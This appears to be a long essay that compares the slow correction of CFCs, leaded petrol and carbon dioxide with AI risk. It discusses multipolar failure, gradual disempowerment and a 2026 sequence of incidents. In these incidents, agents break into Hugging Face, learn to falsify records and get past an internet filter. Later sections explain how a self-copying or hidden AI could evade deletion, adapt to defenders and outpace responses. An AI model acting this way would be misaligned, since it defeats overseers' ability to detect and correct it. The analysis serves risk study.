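CFC-11 has a lifetime of about 52 years in the atmosphere, so about 1/52 of it breaks down each year. From 2002 to 2012 its concentration averaged about 248 parts per trillion, so it should have fallen by about 4.8 a year without new emissions. It fell by only 2.1, so emissions must have added about 2.7 a year, which leaks from old foam and refrigerators could explain. By 2015 to 2017 the concentration was about 230 and should have fallen by 4.4 a year, but it fell by only 1.0. Emissions had therefore risen by about a quarter, to about 3.4 a year. In a fuller calculation, Montzka and colleagues also found an increase of about a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes a year.

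Researchers had to rule out innocent explanations for the CFC-11 measurements. Changes in the winds could have altered the levels at the measuring stations, and faster demolition of old buildings could have released more of the gas. But the difference between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which suggested new emissions in the north, and releases from old buildings would have had to rise implausibly fast. The simplest explanation was that somebody was making CFC-11 again. Measurements of air reaching Hawaii suggested that the emissions came from eastern Asia.

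Within two months the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 in foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced the source with measurements from stations on the islands of Jeju, in South Korea, and Hateruma, in Japan. Both stations recorded sharp rises in CFC-11 when the wind came from certain directions, and the researchers used weather models to work out where that air had been. They found that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, mostly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. The extra emissions accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase.

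China's authorities inspected foam factories and said they had shut down illegal producers. By 2019 the region's emissions were back to their earlier level, as Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported in 2021, and global emissions had fallen by 18,000 tonnes in a single year. The illegal emissions had begun about five years before publication, and the fall came about a year after it.

Publication may not have caused the fall. Park and colleagues found that emissions of two related chemicals, which factories can release while making CFC-11, dropped one to two years before emissions of CFC-11. Production therefore probably began to decline in 2017 or 2018, and some producers may have stopped before the first paper appeared, perhaps because of China's wider campaign against industrial pollution. Even so, Park and colleagues thought timely reporting and the response in China might have helped prevent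 a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

Five years of undetected cheating did little damage because the air already held over 5 million tonnes of CFC-11. The extra 13,000 tonnes a year added up to 78,000 tonnes over six years. But the correction came too late to stop builders from installing foam that contained CFC-11. Park and colleagues estimated that up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 was stored in eastern China than before 2013, and most of it will leak out eventually.

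The investigators were also lucky that two stations happened to be downwind of the emitters. They never traced the rest of the global increase to a particular place, and large parts of the world have no station close enough to identify a local source. In November 2026, the treaty's members discussed building more stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on how to run them, according to the Ozone Secretariat. At the same meeting they considered HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product. For years, scientists have measured more of it in the air than countries' reports can explain. The members asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, so the discrepancy is still unresolved.

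### Leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, who led the team that developed CFCs, had already found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Drivers could buy leaded petrol from 1923. The following year, workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery became delirious, and five of them died.

The US Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol in 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. A government committee then studied 252 men for a few months and found no good grounds for a ban, though it warned that longer exposure might prove harmful and recommended further research. For the next four decades, most of that research came from scientists paid by the lead and car industries.

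In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had learned to measure tiny amounts of lead while working out the age of the Earth, concluded that Americans had about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. The United States set limits on lead in petrol in 1973. By then carmakers had their own reason to want unleaded fuel, because lead ruins the catalytic converters they needed to meet new exhaust rules.

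Once people used less lead, their exposure fell quickly. The kidneys clear about half of the lead in the blood in roughly a month, although lead in bones and soil lasts for decades or longer. Americans' average blood lead level fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre, as James Pirkle and colleagues reported in 1994. People caused nearly all of the delay in this case. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 96 years after Henderson's warning, and some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

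Leaded petrol did very great harm before countries stopped using it, though the estimates are rough. Michael McFarland and colleagues calculated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or nearly three each on average. They estimated exposure in years without measurements by combining blood surveys with data on past petrol use. The UN Environment Programme estimates that ending leaded petrol prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year worldwide, a figure that researchers extrapolated largely from rich countries.

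Lead leaves a child's blood within months once exposure ends, but the child's lost intelligence does not return. Somebody who was a baby in Algiers in 2021 may live with the effects into the 2090s. Measuring only the lead in people's blood would therefore make the correction of leaded petrol's harm look far more complete than it was.

### Carbon dioxide

In 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide increased, and he thought the warming would be pleasant. Scientists advising the US president warned in 1965 that it might be harmful. In the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, governments agreed to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but the convention set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits for rich countries only, and under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each country chooses its own target.

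Fossil fuel emissions were about 22.5 billion tonnes of CO2 in 1992 and will be about 38.2 billion in 2026, about 70% more, according to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). The concentration of CO2 in the air has risen from about 278 parts per million before industrialisation to about 356 in 1992 and nearly 428 now, so nearly half of the increase has happened since governments signed the climate convention in 1992.

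Growth in total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from deforestation, slowed from 1.7% a year in the previous decade to 0.3% a year over the past decade. But land and oceans absorb only about half of what people emit each year, so the level in the atmosphere keeps rising even if emissions hold steady. At today's rate of absorption, emissions would have to fall by roughly half to stop the rise.

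Fossil emissions fell by about 0.4% in 2026, mainly because a war involving Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut oil use. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, so emissions may not have fallen. Deforestation, along with peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia, still pushed total emissions to a record 43.3 billion tonnes. Similar dips in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998 and 2009 were all followed by renewed growth, according to Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026).

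Several processes remove carbon dioxide from the air at very different speeds, so its decline does not follow the simple decay formula. Plants and surface water take up some of it within years, the deep ocean absorbs more over centuries, and rocks absorb the last part over many thousands of years. Fortunat Joos and colleagues combined the results of several climate models in 2013. In their standard case, 41% of a pulse of carbon dioxide remains in the air after a century, close to the 37% for a gas with a 100-year lifetime. After a thousand years, about 23% of the carbon dioxide remains, but almost none of the other gas does.

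Stopping emissions would roughly stop the warming, but it would not bring temperatures down for a very long time. That is why climate scientists work with a carbon budget, the total that people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. The Global Carbon Budget puts the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes, or about three and a half years of emissions at the current rate. To stay within it, the world would have to cut emissions in a straight line to zero in about seven years. In September 2026 the United Nations acknowledged that the world would miss the 1.5°C target within years, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026).

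People could in principle speed up the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. New forests already remove some, but only about half as much as permanent deforestation adds. All the newer methods together remove less in a year than the roughly 2 million tonnes that fossil fuels emit in 30 minutes.

### Why ozone was faster

A small number of companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply, so negotiators could deal with most of the industry at a few meetings. Fossil fuels, by contrast, provide about 80% of the world's energy, and nearly everyone on Earth causes some emissions.

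Having few producers is not enough for a quick correction, though. Ethyl, an American company, dominated the market for lead additives for decades and used its position to defend them. Much later the British-based company Innospec, by then the last major producer, bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying its additive. It pleaded guilty in 2010. DuPont probably acted differently because it could hope to sell whatever replaced CFCs, while the lead companies had much less to gain from a change.

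Substitutes were available for many uses of CFCs, and companies found others quickly once they knew a limit was coming. Spray cans could use butane, and electronics makers found they could clean many circuit boards with water or change the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. Refrigeration was harder. Manufacturers moved first to HCFCs, which damage ozone less, and then to HFCs, which do not damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. Countries did not agree to cut HFCs until the Kigali Amendment of 2016, almost thirty years after the Montreal Protocol. *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) cites the 2022 assessment's estimate that the amendment should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

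Countries also had strong reasons to join the Montreal Protocol. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later stopped selling to them. A country that stayed out could not attract CFC factories, because they would lose most of their customers, and each new member made staying out more expensive. Kyoto had no such penalty. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew without penalty when it was about to miss its target. The European Union came closer to the Montreal approach in 2026, when it began charging importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement.

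The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 governments created a fund to cover the cost. China and India joined the treaty after that. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for the three years to 2029, or about $230 million a year, with nearly half of it left over from earlier contributions. For climate change, rich countries agreed in 2024 to lead an effort to raise $300 billion a year for poorer countries by 2035. That is more than a thousand times as much, but many of the recipients called it far too little.

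The Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs were worthwhile for the United States even if no other country complied. The economist Scott Barrett cites a US government estimate from the 1980s that limiting CFCs alone would cost the country $21 billion and bring it nearly $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits figure depends heavily on how economists value lives saved far in the future, but the limits would still pay for themselves if the benefits were one-fiftieth as large. No country has had as clear a case for cutting carbon dioxide, because each one bears the full cost of its own cuts and receives only part of the benefit.

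That calculation is changing as the substitutes become cheaper. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the emissions that would otherwise come from growing energy demand, according to Carbon Brief. Countries don't need a treaty to install solar panels when these are the cheapest source of electricity. The remaining third must also be offset before emissions begin a lasting decline, and the level of greenhouse gases in the air will keep rising for some time after that.

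## Where the comparison with environmental damage holds and where it fails

People who compare AI with environmental damage may mean that a known harm can continue for decades, as with leaded petrol and carbon dioxide, or that a late correction can still prevent the worst damage, as the Montreal Protocol did for the ozone layer. Pessimists about AI usually use the comparison to make the first point, but the ozone case is at least as good evidence that late correction works.

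How long people tolerate a harm depends mostly on who profits from it, who suffers, and whether anyone can stop it alone. Whether they can still correct it late depends more on how fast it grows, whether it resists, and whether they still have the power to act. AI could closely resemble pollution in who profits and who suffers, yet respond very differently when people try to stop it.

### Harm without an offender

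A guard can disconnect an AI system that breaks into a company. Pollution rarely has a single culprit, since every driver who bought leaded petrol added only a little lead to the air. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how AI could do harm in the same way. His main example is a story about what he calls the "production web".

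In the story, competing software companies sell tools that help managers make more profitable decisions. The tools can do nearly all of a manager's job, and companies that don't use them fall behind. The most automated companies in construction, utilities and similar industries trade more and more with one another, because they negotiate faster than companies run by people. Within a few years they replace nearly all their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Each company tries, roughly, to produce as much as possible. Goods become so cheap that nobody can show in court that customers are worse off.

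By the time people agree that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

Critch tells several versions of the production web story. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries either follow or fall behind. All the versions end the same way because the pressure to produce more remains. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, so it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. Similarly, if the worst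 company in the production web were shut down, the next worst would take its customers.

Countries that closed their own CFC factories risked seeing production move to countries that kept theirs open. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by restricting trade with non-members, and a similar rule might stop automated companies from moving to whichever country regulates them least.

Christiano objected in the comments under Critch's post that the story is about ordinary misalignment. A system is misaligned if it keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want, and won't return their resources when they ask. An aligned chief executive would tell the board what was going wrong. Machines that can secure electricity for factories could also secure food and water for people.

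Critch replied that the boards would have given up the meetings where they might have heard this. Checking in with the board slows an automated chief executive down, so each board tells its own to carry on without asking, even though it wishes other boards would stop doing so. He also objected to treating a nearly aligned system as a fully aligned one, because small losses compound. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what the owners want, about 37% would be left after 10,000 decisions. This calculation assumes that all the errors accumulate and nobody corrects them.

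Christiano also thought that competition would squeeze out human interests far too slowly to matter. He estimated that if most of the world reinvests 99% of its income and one person reinvests 95%, that person's share of the world's wealth falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income reinvested, the drop is only about a third. Keeping people safe and comfortable would take a tiny part of such an economy. Critch agreed about the long run but thought the disadvantage would be larger early on, when companies give up oversight to keep pace. As with a misaligned minority that outgrows the majority, the outcome depends on the difference in growth rates, which neither man had measured.

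Another commenter thought governments would step in. At the time, the United States and its main allies produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than human extinction. If their leaders had honest AI advisers, they would know that they were about to die with everyone else. The commenter therefore expected them to treat the threat like nuclear war, which they have avoided, rather than like climate change. Intervention could fail if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers before anyone stopped them. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance that a single system would take over.

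### Institutions that no longer need people

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a broader argument, which they called "gradual disempowerment". Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does most of this work better, institutions lose a practical reason to care what people want. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version for the ICML machine-learning conference, gives the example of a state that lives on taxes from AI profits. Such a state has little incentive to give its citizens representation, and AI gives it new ways to influence what they believe. Citizens would therefore find it harder to organise just as they lost their bargaining power.

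Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. If they are right, the problem would remain even if most AI systems were aligned, because the aligned systems would be doing the work that makes people unnecessary.

Tom Davidson disputes much of this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that people would lose their wages but by default still own the world's capital, which AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50%. He accepts that states might neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need, but he thinks this would concentrate power in a few people rather than take it from everyone. Only a few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies. If alignment works, they can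 ask a truthful AI where their rivalry is heading, and he doesn't see why they would compete until they had all lost. He guesses that if alignment is solved, humanity as a whole losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of systems, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, would be working on alignment for years. He expects them either to make good progress or to be so badly misaligned that the danger is an ordinary takeover. Defenders of the argument reply that "aligned" normally means a system does what its developer wants, which does not protect everyone else. They also doubt that people could easily keep a share of the whole economy by investing broadly.

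For most people, losing power to a few dozen owners might not be much better than losing it to machines. One difference is that the owners could still correct course, though they might not want to.

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the harm worse and leave out people who notice what is happening and organise against it. His example is a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail, even if it was solvent. People might similarly act on their expectations of powerful AI before it arrives, and Jedlička thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from that reaction as well as from the technology.

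Environmental history partly supports Critch. Several countries banned most CFC spray cans because of a theory, years before anyone reported the ozone hole. But hardly anyone organised against leaded petrol for four decades, because the harm was hard to see. The production web in Critch's story would be even harder to organise against. In the fastest version, its automated companies give away houses and run news sites that present the companies favourably, so governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic.

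### What an aligned system could do

A guard that looks for theft and break-ins would find little to report in the production web, where most companies behave lawfully and please their customers. It would have to measure the companies' combined effect. Scientists detected illegal CFC-11 emissions by measuring the total amount in the air, without needing a list of factories. An AI system could similarly add up how much water, farmland and energy automated companies use, and warn people when the total is on course to leave people too little.

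An aligned AI would also have to find someone willing to act on its warning. One participant in the debate over gradual disempowerment expected people to want honest AI in charge of their organisations, and to use elections and courts against any organisation that went wrong. A critic asked who would be asking the AI for advice. He imagined a law-abiding AI telling its user that only a massive reform of the government would help, then declining to explain how to achieve it because that would get them both into trouble. This is a problem for Barak's approach in particular, because he wants AI to follow the rules and leave changing them to people.

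Even an honest AI can make the problem worse if its owner is in a hurry. It might offer to build a more powerful successor and truthfully tell the owner that the successor has only a 90% chance of being aligned. If the owner accepts, and accepts the same offer from each successor, the chance that the first five successors are all aligned is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argued that corrigible AI, which accepts correction, would solve this kind of problem. Such AI would help users who had not realised they were losing control. But the boards in Critch's story know what they are giving up. Their automated chief executives may even warn them, but the boards go ahead because they fear falling behind. They need an agreement with the other boards. Aligned systems might help negotiate one, but they could not impose it without taking over the decision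 themselves.

The comparison with pollution holds well for harm that many lawful actors cause together. Such harm could continue for decades even if most AI systems were aligned and every safeguard worked.

### How AI differs from a gas

The comparison is weaker for late correction, which is easier with AI in some respects. A CFC molecule can stay in the air for decades after the factory that made it closes, but the owner of a computer can delete an AI system from it almost immediately. Defenders against misaligned AI can also automate their response, which no treaty could do for the ozone layer.

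But the harm can also grow faster, so the outcome depends on how many times it doubles before the response. The table compares CFC emissions, growing at the 3% a year that Newman and colleagues assumed, with the earlier examples of spreading AI. Only the 31-minute figure for agents was measured.

| What grows | Doubling time | Delay | Growth during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC emissions | 23 years | 13 years, from warning to treaty | 1.5 times |
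| AI copies that pay for their own computers | 7 weeks | 80 days | 3 times |
| Agents joining a message board | 31 minutes | 1 hour | 4 times |
| AI copies limited only by a one-gigabit connection | 2 hours 13 minutes | 1 day | 1,800 times |

Governments had time to spend 13 years on CFCs because emissions were growing slowly. A day's delay in stopping an AI system that copied itself freely could do far more harm. In the fastest version of the production web, each automated factory builds five more a day. If the factories all kept working, one would become a million in less than eight days.

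Automatic responses would save time, but they could start a disaster. Critch describes two countries that each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons and retaliate automatically if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people give the final order, but the result is the same because the faulty system reports an attack and they have instructions to retaliate.

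A misaligned system can also hide and adapt, which makes late correction harder. The people who made illegal CFC-11 hid their factories, but the gas spread through the whole atmosphere, so scientists could sample it on the other side of the world. A hidden AI system releases nothing comparable. It needs chips and electricity, but so do the many lawful systems around it. An AI system can also study what defenders have done and try something else, whereas the CFCs left in the air after production stopped could not change how they damaged ozone.

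An incomplete clean-up is much less useful against an AI system that copies itself. A 90% cut in CFC emissions helps for as long as governments maintain it, but if defenders delete 90% of a system's copies and the rest keep spreading at the same rate, the number recovers after 3.3 doublings. That takes a little over five months if the copies double every seven weeks, or about seven hours if they double every 2 hours and 13 minutes.

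An AI system used to stop misaligned ones could itself be misaligned, a risk governments did not face with the instruments they used to measure ozone. One remedy for ozone depletion did cause a new problem, because the HFCs that replaced CFCs warm the climate, but governments had decades to deal with it. If a misaligned guard were strong enough to defeat another advanced AI system, people might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

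The most important difference is that damage to the ozone layer never threatened governments' ability to sign treaties. A misaligned system could attack that ability directly, by taking control of communications, money or weapons. The environmental cases can't show how likely people are to act before that happens. Historians can study only disasters that left people able to study them, so the record would look encouraging even if people had been unlikely to act in time.

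### The war and the pandemic

Aschenbrenner and Barak cite cases where people responded much faster than they have to climate change. Aschenbrenner's example is the defeat of Nazi Germany. Hitler took power in January 1933, Britain and France declared war in September 1939, and the United States entered the war in December 1941. Germany surrendered in May 1945, after tens of millions of people had died. This is good evidence that a late correction can prevent a permanent takeover, but not that the correction comes before most of the harm.

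Germany's opponents could recover from their slow start partly because the English Channel, the Atlantic and the Soviet Union's size gave them time. A misaligned system on a computer network will meet no such barriers unless somebody has built them. The war also supports Aschenbrenner's view that agents don't have to be good to restrain one another, since Stalin's army did much of the fighting against Hitler. But Hitler's defeat left the Soviet Union, another dangerous power, in control of eastern Europe for more than 40 years.

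Barak's example, Covid-19, is closer to a spreading AI system because viruses copy themselves and evolve. In many European countries, infections were doubling about every three days in early March 2020. At that rate, a week's delay multiplies them by five. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist whose modelling had influenced the British government, told members of parliament in June 2020 that locking down a week earlier would have at least halved the country's death toll. Governments had imposed restrictions faster than most people would have thought possible, but they were too slow, and the virus is still circulating.

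Barak himself writes in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that institutions adapt more slowly than AI advances, and that existing systems alone therefore cannot be trusted to make AI safe.

In his review of Carlsmith's report, Aschenbrenner imagines that a frightening incident leads to a moratorium on the most dangerous systems, during which people use narrower AI to work out how to align them. Carlsmith replied that the incident would have to fall within a narrow range, with a system dangerous enough to make the whole world halt a very profitable industry but too weak to take power. Wartime mobilisation and the pandemic restrictions came when the threat was already enormous. With AI, people might have to act while the threat is still smaller than that.

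### Whether AI would speed up decisions

AI might help people decide faster, which nothing in the environmental cases did to the same degree. Carlsmith makes the case in *AI for AI safety* (2025), which describes two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, and in the other, it speeds up safety research, risk assessment and people's efforts to hold back dangerous development. He hopes for a "sweet spot", when AI systems can help a great deal but cannot yet overpower everyone. He says this could fail if people cannot judge the systems' work, if the systems sabotage it, or if the period is too short.

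Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, made a related proposal in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They want developers to work early on tools that help people make forecasts, negotiate, and verify agreements, instead of waiting for the market to produce these tools. If AI is advancing quickly, having such a tool a few months sooner could make a large difference.

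AI could, for example, help two rival companies verify an agreement to slow down. Each company may want to slow down but fear that the other will cheat, and neither wants to show its secrets to an inspector. An AI inspector could examine each company's records, report only whether it had kept to the agreement, and then be erased. But both companies would have to trust the inspector and the records, and in July OpenAI's agents learned to falsify records within days.

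Davidson is fairly optimistic about AI-assisted agreements because so few companies and countries would have to take part, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, so a party that broke an agreement could expect the others to stop cooperating. But his argument assumes that alignment is already solved, and people would need the help less then. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make coordination harder if states use it to influence their citizens. Companies that profit from a harm could also use AI to lobby, as the lead industry used the scientists it paid.

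AI can shorten only the parts of a decision that it can do itself. Suppose governments spend 30 days gathering evidence and drafting a rule, and another 50 persuading those who would lose by it. If AI did the first part in a day, the total would fall only from 80 days to 51. Most of the delay in limiting carbon dioxide emissions since the 1990s has come from conflicts of interest, which better analysis would not have removed. AI is more likely to help where the parties want the same outcome but cannot yet prove that they will keep their promises.

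### Eighty days in 2026

The response to the July break-ins gives some idea of how fast people make decisions after an alarming AI incident that does limited damage. The table gives times in days from 11 July, when agents broke into Hugging Face.

| Day | Response |
|---|---|
| 9 | OpenAI identifies the agents as its own and begins to contain them |
| 38 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
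| 51 | Anthropic announces that it has paused some of its riskier training |
| 63 | Anthropic's chief executive calls for the industry to slow down |
| 76 | OpenAI has announced a broader pause after another incident |
| 80 | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |

The first pause covered only training meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, but restarted it on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had paused training and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

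On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Neither company committed to slowing down if its rivals did not, which is the problem Critch's boards face.

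OpenAI reacted much faster to the next incident. On 20 September an agent got past a filter on its internet access, and the company stopped the training run. Within five days it had announced a pause in most other work that let its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). This suggests companies can learn to act sooner, although OpenAI didn't need anyone else's agreement to stop its own models.

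The White House accord of 29 September covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord sets no legal penalty for breaking these promises. The following week President Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". New York's RAISE Act imposes legal duties on AI developers from January 2027, but the state finalised it before the attack.

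Governments took more than two years to agree the Montreal Protocol after the ozone hole was discovered, so 80 days is quick. But the Montreal Protocol was binding from the start, and its members could tighten it. The accord looks more like the 1992 climate convention, which also set no binding limits. By December, AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model than the one OpenAI released in September.
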